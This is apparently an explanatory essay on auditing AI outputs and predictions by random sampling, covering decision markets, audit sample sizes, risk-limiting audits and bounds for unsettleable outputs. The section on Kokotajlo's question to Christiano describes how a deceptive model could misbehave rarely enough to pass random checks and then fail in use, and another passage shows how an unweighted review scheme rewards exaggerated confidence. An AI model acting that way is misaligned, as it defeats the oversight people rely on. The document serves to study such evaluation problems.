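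None of the programs predicted the results well. No AUROC for biofilm genes exceeded 0.60, either in this fungus or in a bacterium that the researchers also screened, and performance was generally lower than on the usual benchmark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the task was also different. Programs usually have to name the functions of a given protein, but here they had to find all the genes involved in a given function, which Zhou and colleagues think may be harder for a broad function such as biofilm formation.

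The researchers also tested 29 fruit-fly genes for a role in long-term memory and found that 12 had one. Some programs did well on this test, but the researchers had used earlier CAFA predictions to help choose the 29 genes. A success rate of 12 in 29 is useful to a biologist looking for memory genes, but it doesn't show how many the programs missed in the rest of the genome.

A screen of a whole genome is practical only if each test is cheap. For more expensive experiments, the organisers could test a random 250 of the 46,247 proteins that scientists hadn't already chosen to study. Each of those would get a weight of about 185, and each of the 750 proteins that scientists studied anyway would get a weight of 1. The usual margin of error would be about 6 points or less. Nearly all the information about the whole set would come from the 250, because the 750 are a very small part of it.

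The obstacle is persuading laboratories to take part. *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020's*, a review of the field, says that experimentalists can't be convinced to test randomly chosen proteins for random functions. An organiser could pay for the tests, or ask laboratories to list all the experiments they would be willing to run and choose from that list at random. The accuracy claim from the second approach would cover only the listed experiments.

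Random selection also doesn't guarantee an answer. The review points out that a protein may have a function only under certain conditions, so an experiment can't prove that the function is absent. In the biofilm screen, some genes that the database listed as necessary had no effect, sometimes because earlier scientists had used a different strain or different conditions. Asking for a prediction about a specified test is safer, such as whether a strain without a certain gene will form a biofilm on a certain medium within three days. That question has an answer for every gene, though it is narrower than asking what the gene does.

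### When the prediction decides what happens

As in the bail example, a bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes. If it uses a model's predictions to decide whom to lend to, those predictions determine which outcomes anyone will see. The same is true of a drug company that develops only the compounds its model ranks highest.

Updating the model can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example with two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The smaller group is 10% of applicants. The model can rate it above the larger group or rate the two equally, as it would with full information. But if the model starts with even a slight preference for the smaller group, the bank lends only to that group, and those borrowers all repay. The model that best fits their records is then the one with the strongest preference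 allowed.

Fairness measures can fail in the same way. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, considers a common measure that compares how often a lender accepts creditworthy applicants from each group. Among accepted applicants, that rate is 100% for every group by definition, so a lender who looks only at them will never see unfairness on this measure, whoever gets refused.

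The bank can calculate a range without lending to anyone else. The first of these papers sets a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and trains the model against the worst case within those limits. The result stays within a known distance of the result with full information. That distance depends on how many applicants the bank refuses and how wide the limits are. If the bank knows nothing about refused applicants, their chance of repaying could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the guarantee is weak.

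The alternative is to lend to some of the refused applicants at random. Suppose the bank has refused 1,000 applicants and lends to a random 50 of them. Each of the 50 represents 20 applicants, so if 30 repay, the bank estimates that 600 of the 1,000 would have repaid.

AI developers can face a similar choice when they use a low-compute model to decide what a high-compute one should do. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the low-compute model predicts how useful each possible action would be. The high-compute model carries out only the actions whose predicted usefulness is above a threshold, and the low-compute model learns from their results. Under the basic rule, an action below the threshold is never carried out, so the low-compute model gets no direct evidence that it was wrong to reject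 it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not replace exploration when the low-compute model's predictions are uncertain.

### Decision markets

Forecasters who know that their predictions will affect a decision may also have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, analyses this problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts bet on what would happen under each possible action, the decision maker picks an action, and the organisers cancel all bets on the other actions. Experts earn money by making the previous forecast more accurate.

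In their example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B, the organisers cancel the bets on A, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she instead reports 70% for A and 65% for B, the manager hires A, whom she considers the worse choice, and she gets paid for correcting A's forecast.

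Their solution requires the manager to choose at random, giving every candidate some chance of being hired, and the organisers to divide each expert's score by the chance that the hired candidate had of being chosen. Suppose the candidate with the better forecast has a 90% chance of getting the job and the other has a 10% chance. The table shows the expert's expected payment if she earns one unit for each unit she improves the Brier score.

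| Expert's report | Best candidate always hired, scores not divided | 90% and 10% chances, scores divided |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (A 70%, B 80%) | 0 | 0.01 |
| False (A 70%, B 65%) | 0.01 | −0.0125 |

The method works for the same reason as importance weighting. If action a has a chance dₐ and the expert's expected improvement to the forecast for that action is gₐ, her expected payment is

Σ dₐ × gₐ / dₐ = Σ gₐ.

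The chances cancel out of her average payment, so she can't gain by changing them. That payment is the same as if the manager could try every action and score every forecast.

Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that every scoring method needs the random choice. If two experts disagree only about an action that has no chance of being taken, both expect the same score from any given report, because that action will never produce a result. No score can therefore give each of them a strict reason to report their own belief rather than the other's.

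The chance of taking an action can be small, but a small chance makes the payments volatile. If a correction is normally worth up to $100, and an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance is taken, the organisers may owe $100,000. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the largest possible loss grows without limit. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a longer 2014 version, also states that the experts must have no stake of their own in the decision, because a developer's friend might accept a worse score to get him the job.

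Some methods avoid acting at random, but each has a drawback. The 2014 paper shows that a decision maker can often get an honest recommendation from a single expert by tying the expert's reward to how well the recommended action turns out. This produces a good decision but no evidence about the rejected actions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead scores forecasts of something people can observe whichever action they choose, which helps only if that proxy is closely related to the real consequences. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that experts can have a reason to be honest about loan applicants, even under a fixed lending rule, if they report simultaneously and can't tell how the others' reports will affect the decision. However, nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

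### The price of acting against advice

Random choices cost money and can hurt people. In the lending example, 20 of the 50 randomly chosen borrowers default. If the bank loses $5,000 on each, it has spent $100,000, before counting any interest earned on the other loans, to estimate the repayment rate with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The 20 borrowers may also end up with debts they can't pay.

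Whether it is acceptable to withhold advice at random depends mostly on what happens if the advice was right. When Corbin and colleagues simulated withholding a laboratory alert at random 5% of the time, the harm was some unnecessary blood tests. Doctors accept random treatment in clinical trials if they are unsure which treatment is better and the patients consent. They would not give a patient a drug they had good reason to think was poisonous, even if the chance of assigning it were only 1 in 1,000.

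The decision maker can limit the harm by randomising only close calls. A bank might randomly approve some applicants who fell just below the cutoff, where it expects to lose the least. It will then know how accurate the model is near the cutoff. It can still only assume how accurate the model is for applicants far below, because they still have no chance of a loan. The bank should leave those applicants out of its accuracy claim or report a range.

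To find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, the bank only has to approve some of them at random. Testing a prediction that a drug works better than no drug requires randomisation in both directions, so doctors must also withhold the drug from some patients for whom the system recommended it.

Randomising a single large decision, such as which of two power stations a country should build, provides little evidence about accuracy because it yields only one result. It may also lead the country to build the worse power station.

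### Predicting the verdict of a review

An evaluator can often randomise which outputs experts review instead of which actions are taken. The system predicts whether a thorough expert review would find each output correct. The evaluator locks the predictions, draws a few outputs at random, and has experts review those without seeing the predictions. Christiano's counterfactual oversight has a similar structure.

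Random audits deal with all three problems, provided that a review can settle whether an output was correct. A review takes days or weeks instead of years. Any output can be drawn, including those that nobody would have chosen to check. The draw doesn't depend on the prediction, so the system can't affect which of its predictions get scored. Reviewers can also score a prediction without anyone having to grant a bad loan or build the wrong power station to see what happens.

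Suppose the system in the running example gives each of its 700 quick outputs a 93% chance of passing review and each of its 300 slow outputs an 80% chance. Its average prediction is 89.1%, but the true figures are 95% for quick outputs and 70% for slow ones. Experts review 100 outputs at random and, on average, find that the predictions are 1.6 points too high. Subtracting this from 89.1% gives the true accuracy of 87.5%. This is the difference estimator, with the system acting as its own judge. The predictions save few reviews here, because 100 reviews with them give about as precise an estimate as 110 without. But with enough reviews, users would also learn how far to trust the predictions, such as that "80%" on a slow output means about 70%.

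If the evaluator wants to review doubtful outputs more often, it needs to divide each score by the chance of review, as in decision markets. Suppose it doesn't, and penalises the system by the Brier score of each reviewed prediction. It reviews half the outputs with a predicted chance of passing below 80% and one in twenty of the others. For an output with a 60% chance of passing, an honest prediction has an expected Brier score of 0.24 and a 50% chance of review, so the expected penalty is 0.12. A prediction of 90% has a worse expected score, 0.33, but only a 5% chance of review, so the expected penalty is 0.0165. A system trained to minimise its penalty would learn to exaggerate. Dividing each score by the chance of review changes the expected penalties to 0.24 and 0.33, so the honest prediction has the lower penalty.

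The system is still predicting the experts' verdict, which may differ from the truth. If lenient experts pass 92.5% of the outputs, as in the earlier example, a system that predicts 92.5% will look perfectly calibrated. For predictions about events years away, experts can review only the reasoning and the evidence available today. A good score then shows that the system can predict what experts will think of its forecasts, but their accuracy remains unknown until the events happen.

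## How many audits are enough, and what they cost

Experts can judge outputs that no later outcome will ever confirm or refute, but each review takes time, and the evaluator has to decide how many to pay for. The number depends on the claim: a rough accuracy figure needs a few dozen audits, while showing that serious errors are very rare can take tens of thousands.

### The sample-size formula

With an accuracy of p and n random audits, the usual 95% margin of error is m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). Solving for n gives

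n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m².

In the running example, p is 87.5%, so p(1 − p) is about 0.109. In the table, every audit is assumed to take 40 expert hours, and an expert is assumed to work 2,000 hours a year.

| Margin of error | Audits from a long stream of outputs | Expert hours | Working years | Audits from a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 43 | 1,720 | 0.9 | 41 |
| 5 points | 169 | 6,760 | 3.4 | 145 |
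| 1 point | 4,202 | 168,080 | 84 | 808 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many audits, and narrowing it from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many. The last column applies if the owner makes a claim only about the 1,000 listed outputs. If OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were also 87.5% accurate, a 5-point margin would take 137 audits, or 5,480 hours.

The formula requires the accuracy that the audit is meant to measure. An auditor who can't estimate it can assume 50%, the worst case, and plan 385 audits for a 5-point margin. Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for small samples, requires 738. For a list of 1,000 outputs, a correction by the statistician Robert Serfling reduces that to 425. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. The correction lowers the number because each audit leaves fewer unchecked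 outputs to be uncertain about.

For a long stream, the formula doesn't include the number of outputs. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it adopts AI, while the share that people review drops from 10% to 5%. The number of reviews still rises from 100 to 250. If the reviewed decisions are a random sample and 87.5% of all decisions are right, the margin of error improves from about 6.5 points to 4.1. But an audit large enough to measure accuracy can still leave nearly all the errors in place. The insurer used to miss about 112 wrong decisions a week and now misses about 594.

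### What the hours cost

At a hypothetical $100 an hour, a 40-hour audit costs $4,000. That is more than twice what OpenAI said it spent producing each of the ten proofs it announced in August. The 5-point audit in the table would cost $676,000 and the 1-point audit $16.8 million.

Some outputs take much longer to check than others, so the design with the fewest audits may not take the fewest hours. Suppose a quick output in the running example takes one hour to check and a slow one takes 40. Neyman allocation needs the fewest audits for a given margin, but many of them are of slow outputs. To minimise hours, the auditor divides each group's Neyman share by the square root of the time one audit takes in that group. The table compares three designs that all have a 5-point margin.

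| Design | Quick audits | Slow audits | Total audits | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw | 118 | 51 | 169 | about 2,150 |
| Neyman allocation | 68 | 61 | 129 | about 2,500 |
| Neyman allocation adjusted for time | 240 | 34 | 274 | about 1,600 |

Neyman allocation uses 40 fewer audits than a plain draw but takes more hours. The adjusted design uses the most audits but takes a quarter fewer hours than a plain draw. It still audits 34 outputs that are slow to check, because without them the estimate would again cover only outputs that are quick to check.

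### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor checks n random outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ, or about exp(−ne). That chance falls to 5% when ne is about 3. So after n clean audits, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about

3 / n.

This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains that drug regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial. The result is an upper limit, though people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. If none of 300 patients has the side effect, the limit is 1%, even if the drug never causes it.

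Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits with no errors. At 40 hours each, that is 1.2 million hours, or 600 working years. One error in n audits raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7 / n, so the auditor would need roughly 47,000 audits in total to make the same claim. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 26% chance of producing at least one error in 30,000 audits.

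The rule assumes that the auditor catches every error. When a drug is reported to have no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If experts pass two out of every five wrong outputs, as in an earlier example, they catch 60% of errors and the limit becomes 5 / n. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take 50,000 clean audits.

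### Kokotajlo's question to Christiano

Random checks are weakest against a failure that is very rare and very harmful. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this in the comments on Christiano's proposal "Learning the prior". In a simple version of the proposal, people answer a random selection of questions from a large pool, developers train a model to predict those answers, and the model answers the rest. One commenter worried that the model might still extrapolate in strange ways. The reply was that neural networks do well when the training questions and the remaining ones come from the same pool, as they do here.

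Kokotajlo asked why that should be enough. Suppose people have answered N questions and the model will answer 10N more. Even if the model can't distinguish the questions people will check, it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1 / (10N). It would probably get through training undetected and still cause a catastrophe later.

The chance that at least one bad answer appears among the N checked ones is

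1 − (1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 10%.

The chance of at least one among the 10N answers in use is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))¹⁰ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 63%.

The model therefore has about a 57% chance of passing every check and then failing in use. This chance doesn't depend on N, so running more checks doesn't help if the number of answers in use grows in proportion. By the rule of three, developers would need about 30N checks for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. That is three times the number of answers the model will give in use, so checking every answer before anyone acts on it would take less work.

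Christiano agreed that sampling only bounds average quality, and that developers need other methods, such as adversarial training, for failures so rare that they never appear in training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on them. But he thought his proposal was still progress, because without it developers couldn't tell whether a given answer was good or bad, and so couldn't recognise the misbehaviour they were searching for. He wanted to reduce the problem to one of robustness, which means getting a model that usually behaves well to do so on every input.

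Another commenter sided with Kokotajlo, arguing that training on the right questions ensures correct behaviour given unlimited data, but that a deceptive model trained on limited data can still misbehave a small percentage of the time.

A search is more likely than random checks to find a failure if something in the input triggers it, like the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's earlier example. If the model instead fails at random, every question is equally likely to expose the failure. Developers might then do better to inspect the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers, which a language model computes before it produces any text. A search also doesn't measure how often failures occur in use, so it can supplement a random audit but not replace it.

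### "The Verification Tax"

Some claims, such as those about calibration, need more audits than claims about accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies how many labelled answers an evaluator needs to measure calibration, and summarises its argument as "better models are harder to audit". It is an April 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher.

Wang measures miscalibration by the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the last section's example, the system's confidence was 2 points too low on quick outputs and 10 points too high on slow ones, so its miscalibration is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. This is harder to measure than accuracy because the evaluator has to estimate accuracy at each level of confidence. The measure also counts every gap as positive, so chance errors at different levels don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated system will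 look somewhat miscalibrated in any small sample.

The main theorem gives the best possible typical error with m labels as proportional to

(Lε / m)^(1/3),

where ε is the system's error rate and L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for accuracy. With ε at 12.5% and L at 1, the formula gives 1,000 labels for a precision of 5 points and 125,000 for 1 point.

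These figures are rough. The theorem establishes how the error shrinks but doesn't specify the constant in front of the formula, which Wang treats as 1 when calculating the smallest differences that benchmarks can detect. The lower bound also includes a logarithmic factor that the upper bound lacks.

With a fixed number of labels, the formula gives a less uncertain estimate for a better model. Better models are harder to audit only if the evaluator wants the uncertainty to stay small compared with the error rate as errors become rarer. This is reasonable, and it increases the number of audits needed to measure accuracy too. Estimating an error rate to within half its size takes 108 audits when the rate is 12.5% and about 1,520 when it is 1%.

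Wang also describes a sharp threshold where the number of labels times the error rate is about 1, below which no method can detect miscalibration. The derivation sets the gap between claimed and actual accuracy equal to the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, for example, an evaluator has to distinguish a system that is right 99% of the time, as it claims, from one that is right 98% of the time. With far fewer than 100 labels, the evaluator will probably see no errors from either.

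This doesn't apply to larger gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a system states 50% confidence in every answer but is right 99% of the time. Ten audited answers will probably all be right, which would happen only once in 1,024 times if the stated confidence were accurate. Ten labels are therefore likely to reveal the miscalibration, even though the number of labels multiplied by the error rate is only 0.1. The threshold is also less sharp than its name suggests. The chance of seeing at least one error is 39% when this product is 0.5, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

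A third theorem concerns evaluation without any labels. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in every answer. In one case 90% of the answers are right, and in another none are. An evaluator without an answer key sees the same questions, answers and confidence figures in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate. The true calibration errors are 0 and 90 points, so the estimate must be at least 45 points off in one of the cases. Wang gives 50 points as the general bound and applies it to machine judges and to systems that check their own answers.

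The argument is sound as a worst case, and it applies equally to accuracy. It shows that nobody can know how much information a judge's marks contain without some ground truth, but not that the marks are uninformative in practice. A random audit provides that ground truth, so the theorem is no objection to combining a judge with expert labels. Wang also tested whether models' confidence predicts the size of their calibration gaps, and found no significant relationship in most cases (80% according to the abstract, 89% according to the body). This is weak evidence, since the reported statistics imply that some of the correlations involve as few as three groups of answers.

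All three theorems concern calibration. For accuracy, the preprint uses the standard formula 2√(ε(1 − ε) / n), which is nearly identical to the one at the start of this section. However, it sometimes mixes the two measures. One of its headline results, that 65% of the subject rankings on MMLU are noise, comes from comparing differences in accuracy with limits calculated for calibration. In high-school macroeconomics, two models scored 89% and 78% on 390 questions. The preprint counts this 11-point difference as noise because it is below a calibration limit of 13.7 points. The usual margin for a difference between two such accuracies is about 5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

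The theorems also assume that the labelled answers are independent draws from one source, that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and, for the main lower bound, that most confidence figures lie near the system's true accuracy. The smoothness is hard to measure: for one model on MMLU, L is 2.45 in one of the preprint's tables and 5.00 in another. If the miscalibration has a simple form, such as confidence that is too high by a common factor, the preprint's appendix shows that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The cube-root rate is therefore a good reason to avoid confident claims about calibration from a few hundred labels, but I would not use it to set the size of an accuracy audit.

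### Audits that stop early

An owner often only needs to support a claim such as "at least 80% of outputs are right", rather than estimate the system's accuracy. If the accuracy is well above 80%, a few dozen audits may be convincing, and the auditor could stop there. But the simulations by Ameur and colleagues showed that recomputing an ordinary interval after every audit gives far too many false results. Election auditors have a method that allows for checking the results repeatedly.

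Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain it in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Officials draw paper ballots at random and keep going until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If that evidence never comes, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong. (People sometimes take it for the chance that the final result is wrong, which is usually much smaller because most reported outcomes are right.)

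In the simplest version, the auditor starts with a score of 1. If the winner reportedly got 60% of the vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.18 and each ballot for someone else multiplies it by 0.82. The audit confirms the result if the score exceeds 9.9. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough, because 1.18 to the power of 14 is 10.15.

The score behaves like a gambler's money. Every bet is fair if the election was a tie, because the average multiplier is (1.18 + 0.82) / 2 = 1, and unfavourable if the reported winner lost. A gambler who makes only such bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by ten. The auditor can therefore look at the score after every ballot without exceeding a risk limit of about 10%.

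The same method works for AI outputs. To test the claim that at least 80% are right with a risk limit of 5%, the auditor can multiply the score by 0.875 / 0.8 = 1.094 for each right output and by 0.125 / 0.2 = 0.625 for each wrong one, and stop when the score reaches 20. If the true accuracy is 87.5%, this takes about 155 audits on average. An auditor who fixes the number in advance needs about 257 for a 95% chance of confirming the claim. The score method therefore saves an average of about 100 audits, or 4,000 hours, though it will need more than 257 audits roughly one time in seven. If the true accuracy is 95%, it takes about 50 audits on average.

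An audit needs many more checks when the claim is only just true. Lindeman and Stark expect an election audit to need 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55% and 3,860 if it is 52%. In California's 2008 presidential vote, which Barack Obama won with 61.1%, about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots would have been enough. Tasmania's 2016 Senate election was far closer, with a final margin of about 0.02% of the ballots. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) estimates that an audit with a 5% risk limit would need about 16,000 ballots there even if it found no errors. That audit would also assume that only the order of the last two candidates could be wrong.

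Auditors can save work by comparing each sampled ballot with the machine's reading of it, much as experts check a machine judge's marks. Merced County in California did this for two contests in 2011. In the closer one, for mayor, the winner led by about 2.7% of the 7,120 ballots. The auditors stopped after 198 random draws, all of which matched the software's reading.

The risk limit holds only if the ballots are complete and unaltered. Otherwise the audit "might be mere theater", as Lindeman and Stark put it. As in any random audit, the list must also be accurate and the draw verifiably random. Officials must be prepared to count every ballot if the evidence stays weak.

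That last condition is the hardest to meet for AI outputs. Counting a ballot takes moments, but checking all 1,000 outputs at 40 hours each would take 40,000 hours. An owner who can't spend that long can withdraw the claim, which keeps the risk limit intact because a withdrawn claim can't be falsely confirmed. The owner can't stop at a convenient point and report that the audit succeeded.

Auditors who check ballots in batches must finish each batch before deciding whether to stop, because otherwise the ballots they reach first count for more. The same applies to AI outputs, because the quick checks come back first. Suppose the auditor draws 100 outputs and 70 quick results arrive within a week, about 95% of them right. The score is then around 75, well past 20, so the auditor might confirm the claim before any slow result is in. The score would be the same if only 30% of slow outputs were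 right, which would make the true accuracy 75.5%. With all 100 results from the original system, the score would be about 7, and the audit would have to continue.

### Sampling in proportion to stakes

Financial auditors usually care about how much money is misstated, so a $1 million invoice matters more to them than a $100 one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that they commonly draw accounts with a probability proportional to the reported dollar value, which is the upper limit on how much an account could be overstated. If errors in some outputs would do more damage than errors in others, the owner of an AI system can likewise draw outputs with a probability proportional to the damage an error could do.

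Suppose 50 of the 1,000 outputs in the running example each support a $1 million decision and the other 950 each support a $10,000 decision. Five outputs in the first group and 120 in the second are wrong. The decisions are worth $59.5 million in total, of which $6.2 million, or 10.4%, depends on wrong outputs. The table compares ways of estimating that percentage.

| Design | Outputs to check | Standard error (points) |
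|---|---|---|
| 100 draws with equal chances | about 95 | 11.9 |
| 100 draws in proportion to value | about 57 | 3.1 |
| All 50 large outputs and 50 random small ones | 100 | 0.7 |

If every output is equally likely to be drawn, the auditor draws about five large outputs on average, and one extra error among them changes the estimate by nearly 17 points. Making each output's chance of being drawn proportional to its value reduces the standard error by almost three quarters. It also takes fewer checks, because the same large outputs are drawn repeatedly. When there are only a few large outputs, checking all of them is even better.

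Shekhar and colleagues combine this kind of sampling with early stopping. After each audit, their method calculates an interval for the misstated share of the money, and it stops once the interval is narrow enough. The interval remains valid however often the auditor checks it. They also use guaranteed limits, since the misstated amount must be at least what the auditor has already found and at most that plus all the unaudited value. In their simulations, sampling in proportion to value gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four settings, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Uniform sampling without the guaranteed limits had to cover every transaction to reach the target width.

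Their method can also use an AI system's prediction of how badly each transaction is misstated. An auditor who knows that the predictions are close to the truth can use them to guide which transactions are drawn for audit. Otherwise, the method uses the audited transactions to estimate how much weight to give the predictions, and gives them little if they are useless. The evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers controlled how accurate the predictions were.

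This works only if the auditor knows every output's stakes before the draw and every output whose errors matter has some chance of selection. The result is expressed in terms of value at risk. Converting it into the share of outputs that are right would be imprecise here, because the auditor checks only about 16 of the 950 small outputs.

Shekhar and colleagues' method also assumes that an error can't cost more than the transaction's recorded value. This is usually reasonable for a sale, where the company can lose at most the amount it expected to receive, but less so for AI-written code. A change that an owner valued at $100 could take down an entire payment system. The audit would rarely select that change, and the audit's supposedly certain upper limit would be wrong.

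## Outputs that no audit can settle

More money pays for more audits, but it doesn't help when no expert can establish whether an output is correct. Some outputs are only slow to check. A referee who spends weeks on a long proof can usually find out whether it holds. Other outputs depend on a judgement that experts often get wrong, such as whether a set of experiments justifies calling an AI system safe. Some can't be checked at all, such as a forecast of what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

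A random audit corrects the track record only for outputs that take a lot of effort to check. If experts judge the outputs badly, the audit measures how often they approve of them, which may differ from how often the outputs are right. The auditor has no result to count when there is no way to establish whether an output is right.

If reviewers can only mark outputs right or wrong, they have to guess when an output can't be settled, and the auditor may not notice. Suppose nobody can settle 100 of the 300 slow outputs in the running example, and reviewers guess "right" for 90 of them. The other 900 outputs include 805 right ones, so a review of all 1,000 would give an accuracy of 89.5%, with no sign that a tenth of the marks are guesses. The auditor therefore has to report unresolved outputs separately.

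### Bounds on accuracy

The 805 right outputs consist of 665 quick ones and 140 of the 200 slow ones that experts can settle. Even if we know the results for all 900 other outputs, the system's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 80.5% (805 / 1,000), if all 100 unsettled outputs are wrong, to 90.5% (905 / 1,000), if they are all right.

In general, let u be the share of outputs that nobody can settle, a the accuracy of the rest, and b the accuracy of the unsettled ones. Overall accuracy is

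θ = (1 − u)a + ub.

Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, θ lies between (1 − u)a and (1 − u)a + u. The width of this range is u, regardless of the system's accuracy or the number of audits. An auditor can draw an unsettleable output but can never obtain a mark for it, so positivity fails in practice.

The next table applies to a long stream of outputs with the same proportions as the running example. It extends the range at each end by the usual margin of error.

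| Random audits | Reported range | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.7% to 96.2% | 23.5 |
| 400 | 76.6% to 93.4% | 16.8 |
| 10,000 | 79.7% to 91.1% | 11.4 |
| No limit | 80.5% to 90.5% | 10.0 |

The first 400 audits remove much of the sampling error. The next 9,600 narrow the range by only 5.4 points, and any audits beyond those could narrow it by at most another 1.4 points.

Bounds also make systems hard to rank. Suppose a rival system gets all 900 settleable outputs right and has 100 that nobody can settle. Its accuracy is between 90% and 100%, which overlaps with the first system's range of 80.5% to 90.5%. The rival is very probably better, but the bounds alone don't prove it.

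If most outcomes are unknowable, bounds give almost no information. Shen and colleagues studied cardiac-arrest patients, 57% of whom had an unknowable outcome, so bounds on a model's accuracy for these patients would be at least 57 percentage points wide. Researchers have sometimes avoided the problem by recording every such patient as a bad outcome. This resembles the accountants' rule of counting unfinished checks as errors, but it does harm when developers train a model on the records. Shen and colleagues explain that such a model largely learns when doctors tended to stop treatment, rather than which patients could have recovered.

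### Assumptions that narrow the range

An owner can narrow the bounds by assuming something about the unsettled outputs. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits the factor by which the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases that otherwise look alike. The analyst has to choose and justify this limit, Γ. Setting Γ = 1 assumes that the odds are the same for both.

In the running example, 70% of the settled slow outputs are right, so the odds that one is right are 7 to 3. If the odds for the unsettled ones are within a factor of 2 of that, between 54% and 82% of them are right.

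| Assumption about the 100 unsettled outputs | Right among them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 | 80.5% to 90.5% |
| Odds within a factor of 4 of settled slow outputs | 37 to 90 | 84.2% to 89.5% |
| Odds within a factor of 2 | 54 to 82 | 85.9% to 88.7% |
| Same odds | 70 | 87.5% |

The marks on the settled outputs can't show which row of the table is correct. Some outputs may be impossible to settle because their arguments are confused, and those are probably wrong more often than other slow outputs. The table shows how much of the precision comes from the assumption.

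### Rare severe losses

Accuracy counts every error equally, so the range for damage can be wide even when the range for accuracy is narrow. Suppose an error costs $1,000 in any of the 900 settled outputs and $100,000 in an unsettled one. Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure of severe losses, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which here are the 50 most damaging outputs. That average is $1,000 if every unsettled output is right and $100,000 if at least 50 are wrong. Assuming that the odds of error differ by at most a factor of 2 between settled and unsettled outputs narrows this range to between about $36,000 and $92,000.

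Mansouri derives the tightest possible bounds on this measure for yes-or-no outcomes, given the observed data and Γ. In simulations that averaged the worst quarter of losses, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the reported interval from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part of that width due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

Mansouri also tested the method on loans whose repayment he knew, by hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways. The hidden and observed odds differed by up to a factor of 3. When the analysis assumed no difference, it ranked every pair of models and got 16 of 120 comparisons wrong. With the correct factor of 3, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly on the worst 5% of losses and left the other 23 undecided. Assuming too small a factor made the estimated ranges too narrow, and they never contained the true loss when the assumed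 factor was below 2. Even with the correct factor, they contained it in only 11 to 14 of the 20 tests for each model until he widened them to allow for estimation error.

In practice, nobody knows the correct factor. Mansouri also examined 390,644 loan applications made to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. The lender had approved none of the 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660. To estimate losses for those applicants, he had to extend a model of the approved loans to people unlike any approved borrower. Of the three models he compared, one trained to emphasize defaults had the lowest average loss in the worst 5% of cases among approved borrowers, but the highest in the estimate for all applicants with Γ = 1. This is a good reason to distrust the ranking among approved borrowers, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking, because that depends on an extrapolation these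 records can't test.

Outcomes that look unknowable can sometimes be recovered with enough effort, such as by tracing patients who moved to another hospital. In one of Mansouri's tests on the loans with known repayment, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the uncertainty about severe losses when he chose the outcomes that mattered most, and 16% when he chose the same number at random.

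### Reviewers who share the system's errors

An expensive review can also settle every output and settle some of them wrongly. If reviewers pass a share m of wrong outputs and reject a share r of right ones, the audit estimates

θ + m(1 − θ) − rθ

instead of the true accuracy θ. As with the lenient experts in the earlier example, a larger audit doesn't help.

Suppose 60 of the 90 errors in the slow outputs come from a mistaken assumption that is common in the field, and the system and the reviewers both learned it from the same published papers. The reviewers catch the system's other 65 errors but pass these 60, so they report an accuracy of 93.5% when the true figure is 87.5%. After 1,000 audits from a long stream of such outputs, the usual confidence interval would be about 92% to 95%.

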